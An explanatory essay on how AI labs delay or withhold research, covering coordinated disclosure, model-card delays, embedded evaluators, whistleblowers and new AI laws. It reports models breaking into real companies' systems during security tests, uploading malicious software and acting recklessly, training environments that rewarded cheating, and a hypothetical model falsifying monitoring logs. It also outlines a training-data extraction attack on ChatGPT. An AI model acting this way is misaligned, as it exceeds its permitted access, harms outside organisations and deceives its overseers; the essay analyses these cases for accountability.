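On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, all from an unreleased model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that each result took on average about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI added ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but mathematicians could not run the model.

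Someone who only wants to use one of the theorems loses little by this. A proof contains everything needed to check it, and many of these came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. But a reader who can't repeat an AI training experiment has to take the lab's word for the result.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. One of the three is dated 18 September, so the error had probably gone uncorrected for more than two weeks before the release. OpenAI's own staff may have found it, but they had more reason to recheck the work once outside mathematicians were reading it.

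OpenAI had earlier announced that it had many results without giving details, so a mathematician working on an open problem could not easily tell whether the company had already solved it. Nine mathematicians formed the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which is independent of AI companies, and more than 600 people answered its request for views on how OpenAI should release the results. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asked labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use, and warned of "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field" (quoted in Constantin). It also asked labs to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. That would help outsiders judge what the model can do, but they would still need access to it to produce such results themselves.

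### Is six months just an ordinary publishing delay?

A defender of embargoes could reply that academic publishing takes about six months anyway. NeurIPS, for example, usually takes submissions in May and meets in December. Six months is also short compared with patents, where applications stayed secret for a year and a half even after the reform that increased follow-on invention.

AI changes a great deal in six months, and researchers mostly read preprints instead of waiting for the conference. Authors often post preprints when they submit a paper or earlier, so the months of conference review don't usually hold readers up. An embargo does, because it delays the preprint. If the lab also holds back the conference submission, review begins only after the embargo ends. Ordinary publishing delays also affect all papers alike, whereas an embargo falls on the papers that a lab expects its competitors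 to use, which other researchers would probably find useful too.

Until 1996, Williams notes, American policy also gave publicly funded gene-sequencing labs six months to release their data. That year, the heads of the largest labs agreed to release it within 24 hours, to encourage research and perhaps also to discourage companies from patenting genes. The change shows that researchers who depended on each other's data thought six months was too long. Those labs had no product to protect, though, so a company can fairly say that the 24-hour rule was never meant for businesses like its own.

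## What happens to findings about a model's weaknesses?

Some papers that labs delay describe a flaw in a model, such as a way to make it reveal private data or a test on which it does worse than a rival. Delay can protect people, because publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it. Security researchers follow a procedure called coordinated disclosure, which limits how long the delay can last. A lab that holds back a finding because it is embarrassing faces no such limit. If labs do that often, published research will make their models look safer than they are.

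### How coordinated disclosure works

A researcher who finds a flaw first confirms it, then reports it privately to the company that makes the product, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce the problem. The researcher keeps quiet while the company works on a fix, then publishes when the fix is ready or a deadline passes, often after 90 days.

The deadline gives the company a reason to hurry. Without one, it could keep asking for more time while its customers used a product they didn't know was flawed. The researcher can enforce the deadline because the company doesn't control the paper.

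Under a commercial embargo, nobody outside the lab knows about the result, so nobody can use the delay to make people safer. DeepMind's reported embargo has a time limit, but the lab sets it and could presumably extend it. There is little reason to keep a flaw secret once the company has repaired it, whereas a training method may be as useful to a rival after six months as it was at the start.

Coordinated disclosure suits AI models less well than ordinary software. Programmers can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines of code, but a model's bad behaviour comes from its training, and the company may only be able to block the requests that trigger it. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* says that the industry has not had time to develop norms for bugs in generative AI, but that Google still respects coordinated disclosure.

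### A flaw in ChatGPT, 2023

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, reported a flaw they had handled in this way. Language models memorise some of their training text, which can include personal information, and the researchers measured how much of it an attacker could recover from various models. Existing methods suggested that the version of ChatGPT they tested had memorised almost nothing. They then found a kind of request that made it stop behaving like a chatbot and reproduce its training data about 150 times as often. For $200 in fees, they recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages, which they confirmed by matching them against nine terabytes of text from the internet.

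| Date in 2023 | Event | Days since discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | The researchers find the flaw | 0 |
| Early August | Several outsiders independently come across the same behaviour | About 25 |
| 30 August | The researchers tell OpenAI | 50 |
| 28 November | The researchers publish, having given OpenAI 90 days | 140 |

The outsiders did not realise that the strange output was training data. Nasr and colleagues did not realise it at first either, which may explain part of the 50 days before they told OpenAI. An attacker could have made the same discovery, so keeping quiet also carried some risk for users.

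After the paper came out, OpenAI began to treat requests to repeat a word forever as a violation of its terms of service, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’*. That discourages people from using the technique but doesn't remove the memorised text from the model.

If the researchers had told only OpenAI, other developers would not have learned that a model can pass the usual privacy tests and still leak training data. This is a good reason to disclose a flaw publicly even after the company has dealt with it. Seven of the paper's ten authors were affiliated with Google DeepMind, so in 2023 the lab's researchers could still publish findings about a serious weakness in a rival's product.

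### The ChatGPT paper that DeepMind reportedly blocked

Sixteen months later, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT. Sherwood News, summarising the article, mentions both research on flaws in OpenAI's models and research showing that Google's own models performed worse. DeepMind points to its disclosure policy for security flaws.

Both accounts could be true. The policy might cover security flaws, such as leaked data, while the blocked paper dealt with another weakness, such as wrong answers. Or DeepMind might have told OpenAI about the problem and then refused to publish. In that case, ChatGPT's users would have got a fix, but other developers would not have known to check their own models. Outsiders can't tell which happened without seeing the paper, or at least knowing whether OpenAI received a warning.

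Google may have reason to suppress even a paper that embarrasses its main competitor, because a lab that publishes its rivals' flaws can expect them to look for flaws in its own models and publish those. The same weakness may also affect Gemini. Labs could therefore all prefer not to publish such findings, even without an agreement.

Coordinated disclosure helps even less when the flaw is in the lab's own model. The lab would have to fix the flaw, and it also decides whether the paper comes out. Outsiders don't have the finding, so they can't set a deadline. Three former researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind, for example, was reluctant to publish results unflattering to Gemini.

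### Why Carlini left

Carlini, joint lead author on the ChatGPT study, argued in his March 2025 departure letter that research on flaws should be open by default. He evidently accepted some delay, since he had waited 90 days to publish the ChatGPT flaw. On this view, researchers can publish a flaw unless the lab has a reason to keep it secret. Carlini thought the field had too much to learn, in too little time, for any organisation to work it all out alone.

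Carlini also objected to how companies want papers to sound. He argued that scientists should write for other scientists, "without the puff of a PR release" and without a lawyer's hedging. He said DeepMind's leaders shared neither belief. If reviewers press authors to soften their wording, a paper can appear on time but describe a flaw more mildly than its authors wanted. Carlini gave no examples, so we can't tell from his letter how often this happened or whether it changed any paper's conclusions.

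Carlini told his colleagues that it might look to them as though he had "been publishing just fine". A well-known researcher with other job offers can force papers through, and Carlini called it a huge privilege to be able to leave over such a disagreement. A junior researcher might drop the paper instead. Any missing papers are therefore more likely to be by less established researchers, and counting the publications of a lab's best-known researchers would not reveal them.

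### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Labs can also be slow to publish safety test results for models that people are already using. They usually report these results in a system card or a shorter model card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a card, although it said the model beat its competitors on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Three weeks later it published a six-page card, which one AI governance expert called "meager". It published a longer report in late June, about three months after the release.

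That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking promises it had made at an international summit in 2024 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google had promised to "publicly report" its models' capabilities and risk assessments, and to disclose whether outside organisations had taken part in testing. In an open letter published by the activist group PauseAI, the lawmakers complained that the card was late and lacked substantive detail on outside tests. They also objected that Google would not confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, had been involved.

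Five months after the release, Google settled the question about AISI by saying that AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. Google also said it was keeping its commitments, but it did not explain the delay in the statement Nolan quotes.

Much of the disagreement was about when a model counts as released. Google had labelled the March version a "preview" and said in May that a detailed report would come with the final version. The lawmakers wanted the duty to report to begin when the public could first use a model. Their definition makes more sense for users, since a model can do the same harm whatever its maker calls it. They also wanted a set timetable for safety reports, the names of all outside testers and the dates of their tests.

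There is no evidence that Google was hiding a bad result. Its staff may not have finished the report. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) named AISI and several companies, including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, as partners in testing its models. The list gives the public more information than before, but it doesn't show who tested which model, or when.

Other labs drew similar complaints. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's. OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". A promise to report on frontier models is weaker if each company can decide which of its models count.

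### Damaging findings that labs did publish

In the summer of 2026, several labs disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The first case became public in July when the victim, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, reported a break-in without identifying OpenAI as its source, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had been responsible.

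Anthropic then looked for similar incidents of its own and described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In this kind of evaluation, a model has to break into a made-up company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

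The company began its review on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company's database and reached several hundred rows of data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour.

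Anthropic published within a week of finding the break-ins, the earliest of which dated from April. This was much sooner than the 90 days that researchers often allow for a repair, but Anthropic had less reason to wait because it had already stopped the tests. The two organisations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed the break-ins, so it might have been able to keep at least some of this secret.

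#### How Anthropic's account changed

At first Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on badly configured tests, saying Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added unflattering details about how the company trained and monitored its models. During a pause that spring, it had found problems in more than 10% of its training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. Some rewarded cheating and others were broken. Human reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about such tasks. Anthropic had usually checked for bad behaviour only after tests ended, and only in a sample of the transcripts.

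In September Anthropic withdrew its milder explanation of the incidents. While collecting transcripts for METR's independent investigation, it had found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It had also concluded that the models tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly. In a simulated version of the malicious-software incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe.

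Anthropic's early report gave other labs a reason to check their own tests in July, but its first explanation was wrong and more favorable to the company than the corrected one. Anthropic said that its hurry to disclose had limited the first investigation, and it corrected the explanation about six weeks later. A lab could cite this episode as a reason to finish its analysis before publishing. Waiting would have avoided the mistake, but readers would not have known about the break-ins for those six weeks.

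AISI was similarly quick to report an incident in its own testing. Its *Incident Report* describes how AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI noticed the first signs on 28 July and published the report a week later.

Some observers suspected that such reports were partly advertising. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta parodied the July report as a boast that Anthropic's models had outdone OpenAI's. A report of successful hacking does suggest a powerful model, but Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) pointed out that these break-ins relied on basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. The September assessment is harder to explain as marketing, because in it the company told customers that a model it already sold had behaved recklessly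 and that its own tests had missed the behavior.

#### How Google handled similar incidents

Irregular, the company that built the tests in which Claude broke out, had also tested Google's Gemini. In May 2026 Gemini guessed its way into the websites of three real companies. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the labs concerned in late July. Google confirmed the break-ins only on 18 September, when the Wall Street Journal reported them (McKay, 2026, *Google's Gemini Hacked Three Companies in May*).

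*Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google had felt the incidents did not require public disclosure. According to *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays other news reports, Google explained that Gemini had mistaken the websites for part of the test and had stopped each time. Google therefore did not regard this as misalignment, in which a model pursues something its makers do not want. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that "the model acted appropriately".

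Adkins may be right about Gemini. But Anthropic also thought in July that its models had made an honest mistake, and changed its mind after weeks of analysis. A company that publishes only the incidents it classes as misalignment can leave out a serious one because it has not yet studied that incident closely enough.

Separate announcements can also make AI look more dangerous than it is. Over seven weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed incidents from Irregular's tests, and Constantin notes that the news seemed like a series of separate breakouts. Irregular says the incidents were all part of the same issue. A joint announcement in July would have made it easier to see that one supplier's faulty tests had played a large part.

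### What selective publication does to the evidence

If labs are more likely to hold back unflattering results, publication bias will make the published research too reassuring, even when every paper is accurate. Suppose a hypothetical lab completes 100 safety studies of its models, and 40 of them find a serious weakness. The lab publishes 90% of the reassuring studies and 30% of those that find a weakness. Only 12 of the 66 published studies, or about 18%, then report a serious weakness, compared with 40% of all the studies completed.

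| | Reassuring studies | Studies that find a serious weakness | Share that find a weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Published | 54 | 12 | 18% |

An outsider who read everything the lab published would think weaknesses were less than half as common as they are. The outsider could correct for this bias if they knew the two publication rates. A reassuring study was three times as likely to be published, so each published study that found a weakness should count three times. That gives 36 studies that found a weakness and 54 reassuring ones, or 40% again. But DeepMind has not disclosed either rate.

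Delaying publication also distorts the evidence. Suppose a lab completes ten studies a month, four of which find a weakness, and publishes the reassuring ones at once and the others six months later. After one year it has published 72 reassuring studies and 24 that found a weakness, so 25% of its published studies report a weakness. After three years the numbers are 216 and 120, and the share has risen to 36%, closer to the true 40%. But for any model released less than six months ago, every published study is reassuring. People mostly want to know about the newest models, and the lab may have replaced a model by the time its weaknesses are published.

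The real bias could be much smaller than in these examples, since the only evidence that labs suppress unflattering results is a few researchers' accounts. Outside researchers get more attention for breaking a model than for trying and failing, so their papers probably have the opposite bias and overstate how easily models break. The two biases don't simply cancel out, because outsiders and labs look at different things. Outsiders can test a commercially available model, but only Anthropic could search its own transcripts for break-ins the victims had not noticed.

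If a lab decides what it will publish before it knows the results, its choices are easier to check. In its September assessment, Anthropic said it was setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. The process will help outsiders only if the criteria are public and leave the company little room for interpretation.

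It also helps if readers can see that something is missing. When Anthropic redacted METR's November report, METR had the right to say so and to state whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. When a lab blocks a paper, outsiders usually don't know it exists.

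## Who can report a danger when the lab does not publish it?

When a lab does not publish a finding about its model, an outside evaluator may still publish it, an employee may disclose it, or the law may require the lab to report it. In late 2026, evaluators could usually publish their conclusions but not all of their evidence. Employees who took internal material outside the company risked their jobs. Under the new laws, reports mostly go to government offices, which keep them confidential.

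### Outside evaluators

Labs have long invited outsiders to test their models. In September 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access much like an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said these "embedded" evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later.

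According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), however, two people familiar with the private negotiations said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, so they discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

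The fear is reasonable, but, as another person told Reuters, the same material can be both a lab's secret and evidence about its model's dangers. For instance, a description of how a lab rewards its model during training might explain both why the model is so capable and why it cheats.

Both companies disputed parts of this account, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that new firms need its approval for their reports until they know its models better. OpenAI said that it was not asking for a veto over entire reports, and that it usually cuts confidential details and lets evaluators tell readers about any large cuts. Reuters' sources said both labs had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, though by 8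 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

#### What the contracts allow

OpenAI's reply describes a looser arrangement than the one in its earlier contracts. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with evaluators. Evaluators needed written approval before publishing anything, and had to keep confidential anything they learned from a model that OpenAI had not released by the planned publication date. Under one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, four times as long as DeepMind's embargo, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain secret. OpenAI said it reviewed reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and pointed to several it had cleared, including METR's on GPT-5.

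OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that would work inside the company. The terms evaluators have made public give them more freedom than the 2025 excerpts did.

| Agreement | What the lab may remove | What the evaluator may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 excerpts | Anything, since publication needs written approval | The excerpts mention no such right |
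| Transluce at OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI may request cuts of non-public information | Whether the cuts meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI may request cuts of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic may cut any non-public information | That Anthropic made cuts, and whether findings depended heavily on the missing material |

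According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks studying a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, but they may not publish results about internal-only models. This restriction applies where the public has least information, because anyone with an account can test a model that is on sale, while the evaluator may be the only outsider who has seen an internal one. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's safety work and could act on a danger even if the public never hears about it.

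Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights.

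OpenAI also decides in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee worried about a blocked paper therefore can't discuss it with Apollo in confidence unless OpenAI has already approved that employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

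#### What evaluators have managed to publish

METR's work at Anthropic is the best indication of how much an evaluator can reveal under such terms. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's November report, but METR could still disagree with the company in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

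Readers can't check that judgement against the missing evidence, so they have to trust METR. Anthropic accepts this reliance on trust. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Anthropic wants evaluators to see this material and publish reasoned conclusions rather than the material itself.

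That makes the choice of evaluator important, and the labs make that choice. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz relays a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire reportedly turned it down. Labs can also decline a test altogether. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic chose not to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute in September 2026.

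### Employees

Employees know about papers that an evaluator may never think to ask for, but they sign confidentiality agreements and can lose their jobs for breaking them.

#### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people for violating its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal reported that they were safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said an investigation had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not say what kind of information was involved (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*).

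After OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, they published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor, and the letter says he was careful to remove sensitive details from the material he shared. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

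Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might give an evaluator something it needs to understand a danger and still break the company's rules for sharing it. OpenAI has not said what the three passed on or whether METR was already entitled to see it, which an outsider would need to know to judge the case.

Whoever is right, other employees have reason to be more careful. The three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. A list of approved contacts, like the one in Apollo's agreement, partly helps, because employees on it know they are allowed to talk to the evaluators. But the company also knows from the list who is talking to them.

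OpenAI had already fired researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner later said he lost his job after sharing a safety document with outside researchers.

Leading researchers have some protection because labs find them hard to replace. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, and how several colleagues who still worked there then endorsed his concerns. But such public warnings usually omit the internal test results that outsiders would need to check them.

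#### The clause at Google DeepMind

A confidentiality agreement forbids employees to reveal secrets, while a non-disparagement clause forbids them to criticise the company, even using only public information. Many employees at Google DeepMind signed a non-disparagement clause that lasts for life, and in November 2026 the Washington Post reported that some were protesting against it.

Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens of staff discussed the clause and that some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. One anonymous employee argued that people often learn about the harms of AI only when staff speak out.

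Google replied that it had begun removing the clause from new contracts and did not plan to enforce it after people leave. It had not changed the old contracts, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that a Google executive gave British staff the same assurance about former employees that week. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned from DeepMind in October, had already criticised the company publicly despite the clause. Her criticism was about Google's cloud-computing contract with Israel, not a dangerous finding about a model. She told Breese that she had always been prepared to lose her job, but that being sued by Google was a different prospect.

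Google's promise helps people who have left, but current employees with old contracts still have the clause. The company could also withdraw the promise, so staff have good reason to want the words removed. British law already limits the clause, because an employer can't use a contract to stop a worker making a "protected disclosure", such as a report to a regulator about a crime or a danger to health and safety. Workers who go to the press have to meet stricter conditions.

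Even if Google deleted the clause from every contract, researchers would still have a duty of confidentiality and could not give a blocked paper to a journalist. Former staff could say that DeepMind suppresses unflattering results, but they would have trouble proving it without breaching that duty.

### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have each written rules that require labs with the most powerful AI models to explain how they manage severe risks and to report certain incidents to the authorities. None of these rules requires a lab to publish a research paper.

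| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Published in July 2025; the EU can enforce the underlying law from August 2026 |
| What the public gets | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same as in California | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce severe risks |
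| Deadline for reporting an incident to the authorities | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

#### California

SB 53 places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must publish a report by the day it releases a new or substantially changed model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. Google's three-week delay in publishing the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card would probably break this rule, even for a "preview", because the duty begins when the company makes a model available for others to use.

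The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or the release of a biological weapon. Most of the weaknesses that researchers write papers about fall well short of that, and the ChatGPT flaw of 2023 would not have qualified.

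Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers catastrophic harm, and injuries or deaths that result from the theft of a model or loss of control over one. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-ins of summer 2026 may have fallen outside the definition, since nobody was hurt. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the office will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

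The company must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments it has made of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. These summaries, the safety framework and the incident reports can all cover a model that the company has not yet released.

#### New York and the European Union

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. For a hidden finding, the main difference is the shorter deadline. A company will have 72 hours to report an incident once it determines that one has occurred. A new office within New York's financial regulator will receive the reports.

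The EU's code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most powerful models, normally by the time they release it. They must update the report if they learn something that seriously weakens their case that the model is safe enough. They also promise to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The AI Office could therefore learn of a weakness no later than the readers of an embargoed paper, and possibly much sooner.

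Incident reports are due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

#### Trade secrets and whistleblowers

Labs may remove trade secrets from the documents they publish under SB 53, along with details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they cut and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. New York's rules are similar. The EU code lets companies cut sensitive commercial information from the public summaries, but the AI Office receives the fuller report.

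SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate or correct it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give each person who reports through it monthly updates on their response. The list of protected recipients does not include newspapers or evaluators such as METR. An engineer outside the safety team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct.

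The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's labour law protects current and former employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The directive can protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. But it mainly helps people who work in the EU, and most frontier-lab researchers work in the United States or Britain.

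### One hidden finding, duty by duty

Suppose that on 1 February 2027 researchers at a large lab discover that its best model sometimes writes false entries in the log staff use to monitor it when it takes a forbidden shortcut. The model has been on sale since December, but the researchers have seen this behavior only in tests designed to provoke it. Their paper also explains a change in training that fixes the problem, so the lab classes the paper as strategic and embargoes it until 1 August.

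Now suppose that on 1 March staff find the model doing the same thing in ordinary work inside the company and immediately conclude that the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The lab has signed the EU code and reports every three months in California.

| Duty | If it happens only in tests | If it also happens in ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report to California | No | Yes, by 16 March |
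| Incident report to New York | No | Yes, by 4 March |
| Incident report to the EU | No | Only if it causes serious harm |
| Updated model report to the EU | Only if the finding seriously weakens the safety case, or a six-month update falls due | Very likely |
| Quarterly summary to California | Only if the lab has assessed it as a catastrophic risk from internal use | Yes, once the lab has made that assessment |
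| Public report | Only with a new or substantially changed model | The same |
| Publication of the paper | No | No |

If the lab sees the behaviour only in tests, it may be able to keep the finding secret until August, depending on how serious it thinks the problem is. Once the behaviour appears in ordinary work, two American states learn of it at least four and a half months before the paper comes out. Neither state has to tell the other labs, whose models may have the same flaw, and the incident reports don't have to include the training change that fixes it.

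The lab could not deny the problem in the meantime, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A safety researcher at the lab could report the danger to the attorney general, but would need reasonable cause to believe that it was specific and substantial, which is harder to show with test results alone. An evaluator working at the lab on Transluce's terms that found the problem could publish it, because the model is being sold. The lab could, however, ask the evaluator to leave out the fix.

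## When does withholding research make people safer?

Withholding a dangerous result makes people safer if attackers are unlikely to find it soon and somebody uses the delay to prepare a defence. Outsiders can't prepare one during an ordinary commercial embargo, so such embargoes usually do little good. Some findings justify secrecy, at least for a while. The weaknesses in the mathematics behind internet encryption that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in late 2026 look like good examples.

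People defend secrecy about AI research because criminals or hostile governments might use a paper to do harm. They also argue that a lab that publishes how to build better models speeds up its rivals, which leaves everyone less time to make the models safe. A paper on imitating people's voices mainly raises concerns about misuse, while one on a cheaper way to train language models mainly raises concerns about racing.

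### Does a paper help attackers more than defenders?

In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information. Instructions for making a nerve agent are an obvious example. Most research is less clear-cut, because people trying to prevent harm can read it too. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe therefore asked whether publication gives more help to those people or to the people who would cause harm, and identified five factors that affect the answer. These factors can be very different for a flaw in a web browser than for a method of imitating voices.

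Publication does less harm if attackers would have had the knowledge anyway. Criminals constantly search for browser flaws and sell them to each other, so they may already know about a newly published one. Few criminals could invent a new way to train a voice model, so publishing one is more likely to teach them something new.

Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. They can often exploit a browser flaw by running a short program someone else wrote, whereas a paper on voice imitation is hard to use for fraud until somebody builds an easy tool from it. Defenders have to be able to use the research too. Browser makers employ people who read security papers, but a pensioner who gets a call in her grandson's voice has probably never seen an AI paper.

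The remaining factors are whether a good remedy exists and whether it can reach everyone at risk. Publication can bring in more people to look for a remedy, but that only helps if there is a good one to find. Programmers can nearly always correct a browser's code, but there is no such fix for the human habit of trusting a familiar voice. A browser can also update itself overnight, whereas banks would have to change how they identify customers by telephone.

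Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that publishing software flaws often favours defenders, but that AI researchers can't assume the same about their own work. AI research varies widely, though. A weakness in a chatbot is like a browser flaw in that a single company runs the chatbot and can block a harmful request for every user at once, even if it can't remove the cause.

AI may also be changing whether publishing security research on ordinary software makes people safer. Researchers at the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs roughly 70% of the web. PHP's developers issued emergency patches on 21 October 2026, but attackers moved so fast that some organisations took their sites offline, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*. If AI makes flaws quick to find and patches still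 take weeks to install, a paper on finding flaws faster could help attackers more than defenders.

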